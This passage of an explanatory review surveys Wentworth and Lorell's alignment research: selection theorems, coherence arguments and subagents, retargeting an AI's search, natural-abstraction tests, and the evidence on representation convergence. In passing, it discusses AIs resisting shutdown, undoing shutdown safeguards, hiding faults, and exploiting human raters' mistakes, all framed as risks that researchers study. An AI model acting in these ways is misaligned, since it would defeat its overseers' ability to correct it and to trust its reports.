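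The theorem requires perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory, and training guarantees neither. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion, drawn by a reader of Wentworth's post, that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks would provably build and use models of their environments. The theorem also allows any reversible encoding of the probabilities, so a network could contain a model in a form that nobody knew how to read.

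Wentworth measured success by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He left open the case closer to the original problem, in which a regulator with imperfect knowledge tries to make an outcome predictable. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later gave a proof for that case, and the LTFF funded the fellowship that produced it.

### Markets, committees and coherence

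The best-known candidates for selection theorems are the coherence theorems. People often take them to show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards than some alternative. In arguments about AI risk, people add the premise that advanced AIs will avoid dominated strategies, and conclude that these AIs will maximise expected utility. Many writers expect such maximisers to seek power and resist being shut down.

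Wentworth came to doubt the first premise because of financial markets. It is extremely hard to extract free money from a market, so a market ought to have a utility function, but when he looked for one, he found that economists had already shown that markets generally don't have one.

A market's behaviour depends on which of its traders are rich. Suppose a market holds equal numbers of Apple and Google shares. Half the wealth belongs to traders who keep two thirds of their money in Apple and the rest in Google, and half to traders who do the reverse. The shares then trade one for one. If the traders who favour Apple had four fifths of the wealth, one Apple share would buy one and a half Google shares. The market holds the same shares in both cases, but the exchange rate depends on how its history has distributed wealth, so no utility function over shares can describe it.

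In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth proposed describing such systems as committees. His example is a committee choosing a pizza, where any change needs unanimous agreement. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, but won't swap either topping for the other. Their joint preferences are incomplete, yet no series of trades they accept can leave them worse off. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, and suggested that people may be like this too. His argument covered choices without uncertainty, and he left the version with probabilities as a conjecture.

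The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He went through the results that people usually cite for it and found that none supports it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness, but it is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness. Dutch book arguments, which use sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences.

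Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley tests for indifference by adding a dollar to one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets the extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

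The standard argument against such gaps is a money pump. The agent turns down the egg and a dollar for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley replied that its preferences allow both choices but don't require them. It can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and so keep the album. He proved that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what trades are coming and that it can predict its own later choices.

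Thornley is right about the theorems, and Wentworth had already said in 2019 that incomplete preferences need not lead to exploitation. But by June 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind, because Nate Soares of MIRI had persuaded him that a committee could do better, judged by its own members' standards. Wentworth and Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*

They proposed that the members can make contracts in advance. Suppose two trades are equally likely to come up. One would lower the first member's utility by 1 unit and raise the second member's by 3, and the other would do the reverse. Members who vote on each trade as it arrives will veto both. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever one comes, each expects to gain 1 unit. Members who signed every contract of this sort could come to accept any trade that raised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The committee would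 then behave like a single agent with complete preferences.

This requires members who can assign probabilities to future trades and bind themselves to an agreement. The likely trades also can't all favour the same member, or the other would have no reason to sign. Wentworth and Lorell offered an intuitive argument and hoped that someone else would make it rigorous. It gives a good reason to expect some pressure towards complete preferences, but it isn't the missing theorem. Thornley's policy stops an agent from ending up with something worse than an option it turned down, but Wentworth and Lorell argue that the agent may still miss gains that all its subagents would have welcomed in advance.

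Thornley has since tried to use incomplete preferences as a safeguard. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposed training AIs to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they would have no reason to resist. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a capable AI might fill in the missing preferences and undo the safeguard. That depends on what contracts or changes to itself it could make, which is hard to determine without studying trained systems.

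### Modules and interfaces

Wentworth repaired the regulator theorem and made his argument about committees before he announced the programme in September 2021. Progress after that was slower. In *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (2022), he wrote that a wide gap remained before the theorems could help people understand networks, and that "we need the actual theorems."

One obstacle was finding the right definitions, because a theorem built on the wrong ones would have to assume a lot and would prove little. Organisms are highly modular, meaning that their parts interact much more internally than with one another, and researchers have found something similar in neural networks. Wentworth wanted a theorem explaining when selection produces modules. But he told AXRP that the usual measures, based on the pattern of connections in a network, were crude substitutes for a measure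 of how information flows between parts.

Wentworth argued generally that modules hide internal details so that changes have smoother effects. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), thought Wentworth might have the biological explanation backwards. Steiner suggested that modular body plans let a small mutation make a large change, such as adding a whole body segment, without automatically doing harm.

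Wentworth and Lorell returned to the problem in *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*. They imagined training two electronic components in series so that the digital output, 0 or 1, matches the input. Training fixes only the behaviour of the whole, so the components could use any code between them. For example, very high or very low voltages might represent 0, and voltages in between might represent 1. Each possible code is an interface that limits what each component may do.

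Once the interfaces are fixed, the components can vary independently, so the total number of working combinations is the product of the number of settings that work for each component. A code that allows 1,000 settings of the first component and 10 of the second allows 10,000 combinations, while one that allows 200 of each allows 40,000. Wentworth and Lorell's educated guess was that training will tend to find interfaces compatible with nearly the largest possible number of settings. If so, researchers could predict some of a network's internal structure by counting the settings that different interfaces allow.

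A commenter objected that real training tasks leave few settings free, because a network can always use spare capacity to memorise more data or make slightly better predictions. He suggested looking at one input at a time, since most of what a network has learned is irrelevant to any particular input, which leaves the corresponding settings free to vary.

A reader of *The Plan* raised a further objection to theories of this kind, that counting settings would miss how hard a solution is for training to find. Training improves a network step by step from its current settings rather than surveying every possible setting. A solution with 1,000 pieces that are useless until all are in place would take impossibly long to find, but one that can be learned in useful chunks of up to 50 pieces would be far easier. In *The Plan*, Wentworth described the interfaces piece as "not a solid, well-developed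 result" and probably the wrong approach, but recommended it as a rough example of the kind of theory he and Lorell are looking for.

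## The plan for using the theory, and tests of it

Wentworth wants to use natural latents and selection theorems in a plan for alignment, which he updates in a post every December. The first version, *The Plan*, appeared in 2021, and the latest is *The Plan − 2025 Update*. The last three versions came out in the final days of the year, so a 2026 version is not yet due.

The plan starts with understanding abstraction well enough to build interpretability tools that still work on unfamiliar networks. Researchers would then use the tools to search an AI's own concepts for one that would make a good goal, and point the AI's planning at it. Wentworth regards this as the middle case in a range of possible plans, and he looks for problems that would obstruct most of them. Abstraction is his main example. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. To give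 an AI that goal, people would need a general way to connect a person's concept of the tree to the actual tree.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth described the last step in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. This step assumes that the AI has roughly human concepts and plans with a general search process, one that can look for ways to reach many different goals. Engineers would find the AI's internal representation of the chosen target, find the search process, and set that representation as the search's goal.

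This would remove a standard problem in alignment: an AI trained to pursue one goal may come to pursue another that earned the same rewards. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth gave ordinary training on human ratings only about a 10 per cent chance of working, even though he expected networks to learn human-like concepts. People make predictable mistakes when they rate an AI's work, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those mistakes, and a capable AI that pursued it would exploit them. Retargeting avoids the ratings, but people must still choose the target. Wentworth did not think the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

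Some commenters doubted that trained AIs would contain such a search process. One pointed out that an AI can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans with only 10¹⁵ operations. Most of the work must therefore be choosing which few plans to consider, and changing the AI's goal might not change how it chooses them. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its shortcuts for judging positions all concern winning, and they would be little use if its goal were changed to collecting as many pawns as possible.

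Wentworth replied that a mind can generate shortcuts for a new goal. For example, someone planning a route through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which paths are promising. This works for any start and exit. As evidence that people retarget their own planning all the time, he also mentioned a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and setting moderation policies for LessWrong. The first commenter accepted that a trained AI could work this way, but still expected real ones to depend more on skills specific to their training.

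Imposing a lifelong goal is much harder than imposing a task that lasts a few days, and readers of the 2025 version argued about the difference. One observed that people can plan for goals quite different from their own, and do it almost as well as usual, so their ability to plan must be largely separate from what they want. Another agreed about short tasks but imagined editing a clever person, alone on an island for 50 years, to work on one chosen problem in number theory. This reader argued that solving a hard problem requires the freedom to ask what is worth thinking about, and that a person with that freedom will eventually ask why they are working on this problem. After some hours of thought, the same reader became a little more hopeful about retargeting an AI to well-defined research problems, but still thought human values looked much harder. Alignment by this method needs lasting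 retargeting, and nobody in the exchange had a convincing way to achieve it.

### Why theory comes first

Wentworth compares alignment to building a mile-high tower in 1600. Builders would get there faster by studying materials and the strength of beams, and assembling the tower only near the end, than by putting up a series of ever taller towers. Modern engineers can often get a new kind of bridge right the first time because they can test its parts separately and predict how they will behave together, but nobody can yet do this for minds.

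Trial and error also fails when nobody notices a fault, and people who missed it ten times will probably miss it again. An AI might hide its faults, or become so capable so quickly that there is no second attempt. Wentworth thinks extra research matters most for problems that trial and error can't fix, because he expects ordinary development to take care of the others.

Part of Wentworth's case concerns what makes a definition safe to build on. Suppose a measure of how good an option is never errs by more than ε. The highest-scoring option is worth at least its score minus ε, and the best option scores at least its worth minus ε, so the highest-scoring option is worth at most 2ε less than the best. Errors therefore do little harm if they are small everywhere. The dangerous measures are accurate in familiar cases but badly wrong in others.

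His example is an engineer who ensures that the radio signal leaking from a device has zero correlation with the signals inside it. An eavesdropper can still learn something from subtler statistical patterns. If the leak has zero mutual information with the signals, no eavesdropper can learn anything from it. Wentworth wants definitions of concepts that are robust in the same way.

These are good reasons to want a theory, but they don't show how much theory should come before work with real systems. Wentworth himself notes that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He has therefore tried to organise his work around an engineering goal, a "thermometer of abstraction" that could measure the abstractions in any system.

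Wentworth expects human understanding to remain the bottleneck even when AIs can do alignment research. He compares people who would hand the problem to AIs with the client in a comedy sketch who demands seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink. Understanding the request would help the client more than hiring a better expert. He also thinks training on human approval rewards an AI for hiding problems, which makes bad research harder to spot.

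Lorell's 2026 proof with language models partly supports this view, because he and Wentworth had already stated the conjecture exactly and a computer could check the answer. Neither is true of the question of what a theory of abstraction should contain. Still, the proof shows that AI can help a lot once people have stated a problem precisely, so people may be the bottleneck for less of the work than the comparison with the client suggests.

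### How the plan has changed

In 2021 Wentworth's target was an AI that learned human values and acted on them. He thought the plan had a better than even chance of working in time, and he expected alignment to become a field with agreed questions and methods within about five years. By *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he had widened the possible targets to include corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and doing what its user means. He now thought the choice should depend on which of these an AI's concepts could express, which researchers would have to find out empirically.

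The 2023 version divided the research in two. One part would identify natural abstractions in the world, and the other would identify the structures inside a trained system that represent things. Wentworth hoped to connect the two with a "grand theorem" showing that the internal structures tend to match the external ones. Researchers would then know where in a network to look and how to translate what they found.

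By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the wider field would settle on shared methods, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50 per cent. He and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three or four times as productive to be roughly on track. He guessed that the excitement about the new reasoning models was overblown, in which case he thought AI that could improve itself was about ten years away and another slump in AI was likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he expected self-improving AI in two to three years.

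The slump did not come. Wentworth had written in 2021 and again in 2023 that he would change strategy when only 18 to 24 months remained. By his shorter forecast, that would be between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026. But in the 2025 version he planned to keep working on basic theory until very late, and he gave no new date for the change.

The research changed most in 2025. Natural latents had taken up most of the previous two years, and Wentworth still thought they were arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the problem. But he and Lorell were now mainly looking for the next foothold, without knowing what it would be. The theory can identify the quantities that matter in a gas, for example, but not the law that connects them. It also provides no way to fill in realistic fine detail from a summary. Wentworth also wants to know why so many technical diagrams, from circuits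 to dependency graphs, share the same basic format.

The half of the research on trained networks was even less developed. In 2021 Wentworth privately expected the whole plan to take about eight years, including about three for the core concepts. Four years later he was still looking for some of those concepts.

### The 2021 simulations

Wentworth's first numerical test used an artificial world of 50,000 variables. He placed them on a plane and linked nearby ones in a mesh of triangles, so that most pairs were many steps apart, as in physical space. Each variable was a randomly weighted sum of the variables feeding into it, plus independent Gaussian noise. A reasonable way to picture this world is as a solid object whose parts pull on one another while heat jostles them.

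Wentworth picked two distant patches, of 109 and 129 variables, and made a table of the covariances between every variable in one and every variable in the other. In a linear world like this, the table's rank (the number of independent patterns in it) is the number of variables needed to summarise everything in one patch that is relevant to the other. The rank could have been as high as 109. The four largest patterns had sizes of about 599,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001. Wentworth attributed anything around 0.001 or below to rounding error, which left about three summary variables. A more generous count gave only seven.

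Comparing the first patch with a third gave a similar number. Two of the summary variables were almost the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. When he enlarged a patch, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the summary did not, so the summary was more than a list of what lay on the boundary. He had also chosen weights that avoided two easy cases. With smaller weights, noise would have erased everything over a distance, and with larger ones the whole world would have moved together.

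These results support the claim that a small summary can hold all the information that is relevant far away, and they show that distant observers can share much of that summary. But when Wentworth linked variables at random, so that any two were only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and matched only some of the time. The simulation contained no human concepts or learning system, so it could not test the rest of the hypothesis.

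The LTFF granted Wentworth $35,000 for tools to extend the tests. He planned to simulate realistic systems and see whether the surviving information matched things people recognise. He would then train networks in simulated worlds and check whether they learned the same summaries.

He explained in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a report on the first six months, that this approach had failed because of chaos. He had hoped to treat a complicated system as many small regions, each nearly linear. But the path of a chaotic system leaves any small region and later returns close to where it began. Which information survives depends on what happens in between, so it can't be worked out from the region alone. Exact calculation was also impractical, because the space needed to write down the probabilities grows exponentially with the number of variables.

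Wentworth returned to theory, and the main result was the Telephone Theorem. He still felt very close to a program that could take in a simulation and list its natural abstractions. In December 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate by mid-2022, but at the end of 2022 he reported that this "basically didn't happen". He has not announced the program in any later version of the plan.

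### Physical systems and image networks

Wentworth and Lorell do most of their day-to-day testing in conversation, working out how the mathematics would apply to familiar systems. One of their favourite examples is a rigid object moving through space. A computer can represent the object as a set of connected particles or as a grid that marks the cells it occupies, and can redraw the particles or the grid as the object moves. A good theory should find the same object under every description. The test is well chosen because *Natural Abstractions* objected that Wentworth's earlier results depended on the choice of variables.

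When an idea survives, they spend a few days coding a small example. They have used a standard model of magnetism, equations for reacting chemicals, and the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The published results are limited. In 2022, Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life. In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, where a working theory might lead to much more efficient simulators, without notable results.

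Wentworth learned more from an older test, which failed. He looked for a simple probabilistic model in the equations biologists use to describe how *E. coli* steers. The equations left the model badly underdetermined, so the answer was extremely unstable. He concluded that people rely on further constraints when they see something as an agent, and that his definition lacked them.

In 2022 Wentworth calculated a local version of natural abstractions in a small network trained on handwritten digits, and reported that it worked quite well. In late 2023 he and Lorell began building an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside a standard image generator. They spent three or four months on it, but it worked poorly and they learned little from it. They came to regard the project as a major mistake.

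Wentworth later said that the two experiments had succeeded to about the same degree. In the first, he had been content to move anything in the picture in any natural way, whereas the editor had to make specific changes, such as moving one person's head. The 2022 success was therefore modest. The pair had started another project with an image generator by the end of 2024, but Wentworth reported no results from it in the 2025 version.

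He prefers image networks to language models because words are already human abstractions, whereas a network trained on photographs has to build up a concept such as "dog" from pixels.

### Do trained networks converge?

Other researchers have produced far more evidence from trained networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if one was trained only on images and another only on text. This work is directly relevant to Wentworth's plan for studying networks, which also involves comparing different designs and looking for convergence.

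One common test uses 1,024 captioned images. For each image, researchers find the ten most similar images according to a vision network, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023).

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the early evidence came from misleading measures. Scores on measures that compare the whole arrangement of the examples rise with the width of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. On one popular measure, two sets of noise score about 0.5 if each has as many dimensions as there are examples, and about 0.8 if each has four times as many dimensions as examples. Researchers also tended to report the best match among all pairs of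 layers, which gives deep networks more chances to get a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the pairs and measuring how high the scores were by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement then disappeared. There was still significant agreement between networks on which examples were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

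The agreement between vision and language is real but limited. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found a best score of 0.143 on noisy Wikipedia captions, which means between one and two neighbours in ten matched. With more careful captions, the best pairs scored above 0.3. Two vision networks reached 0.538. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between vision and language, although the language models used between 1,536 and 5,120.

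It is less clear whether agreement grows with capability. Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that the trend seen in older language models did not extend to newer ones. Herbst and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that the trend depended on the captions. The correlation between agreement and scores on a broad knowledge exam was 0.66 with detailed human captions and 0.26 with short synthetic ones. They found no significant correlation between agreement and skill at mathematical problems. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), studies in this area conflict because they apply different criteria of similarity. Most of them also use still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that convergence among models that predict the effects of actions remains largely unexplored. Such models matter more for AIs that plan.

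*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers do not agree on what the networks are converging towards. Natural latents are one precise candidate, but similar representations are not enough to show that networks have them. Two networks that stored every pixel of each photograph would agree perfectly about which photographs are neighbours. The stored pixels would not be a natural latent over the parts of a photograph, because nobody can recover the whole picture from one part. Two networks could also encode the same natural latent and disagree about neighbours, since the definition allows any reversible relabelling.

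A proper test would involve choosing the parts, such as an image and its caption, and then checking that each part alone reveals the latent variable and that the two parts are independent once that variable is known. The agreement between vision and language networks is indirect evidence for the first condition, since each network gets the shared structure from its own kind of input, but it is not evidence for the second. Even if a latent variable passed both checks, two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged.

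### Objections to the theory behind the plan

The reader of the 2025 version who doubted that love and humour would be natural concepts for an AI also pointed out that people's values change as they learn and reflect, and that the direction of change may depend on the human kind of mind too. An AI built differently could therefore start with human values and develop them in ways that people would reject. Its makers might have to aim at something indirect, such as what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but the reader doubted that an AI would form that concept unprompted. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which came out of an LTFF-funded fellowship, raises a related objection about dependence on the observer.

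Another reader replied that a human-like design would help with having human concepts but not with being able to point at them. Wentworth's own best answer came in 2022, when he stopped assuming that human values had to be the target. Corrigibility might be a natural concept even if love is not, but so far he has only a plausible argument that corrigibility is one.

Some concepts may also be natural but too vague to use. A commenter on *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) suggested that an AI might learn what trees are, but that its safety could depend on whether a palm counts as one. One reply was that words refer to clusters of similar things, and the natural abstraction is a summary of the cluster, such as its average and spread, which has no sharp boundary. The commenter answered that an AI would still draw boundaries when it made decisions, and that different training data would put them in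 different places. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* makes a similar case against retargeting. Wentworth's argument about small errors doesn't remove this worry, because it requires the errors to be small everywhere, including at the edges of a concept.

Several readers thought the theory generalised from too few examples. One compared it to leaping from a few particulars to the most general principles, a method Francis Bacon criticised. This reader also thought the theory lumped together individual objects, such as a particular tree, and categories, such as trees in general. Another thought that looking for a formula for good concepts was like looking for a formula for a strong economy. The tests partly support the objection about generalising. The theory works best on gases and repeated coin flips, which are very simple examples, and it made little progress with the Game of Life or fluids.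 However, many good theories began with simple cases, and Wentworth's list of missing pieces shows that he doesn't consider this one complete.

The last objection concerns how networks learn. Wentworth expects to need something like singular learning theory, which describes what a learner will favour when many settings of a network fit the data equally well. The reader had this theory in mind when objecting that counting settings ignores how training searches through them. The theory's standard version describes an idealised Bayesian learner, whereas real training adjusts the settings in small local steps.

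In the reader's rough calculation, finding a useful piece with n parameters takes about eᶜⁿ steps, where c is a constant. A solution with 120 parameters that was useless until complete would take about e¹²⁰ᶜ steps. If the network could first learn two useful pieces of 50 parameters each and then a link of 30 between them, the total would be only about 2e⁵⁰ᶜ. The reader had not worked this out properly or tested it, and agreed that the theory was a good place to start. Wentworth had claimed only that the theory provides the right mental picture. But if the reader is right, training could miss a natural concept because no part of it was useful on its own, and the grand theorem would have to allow for that.
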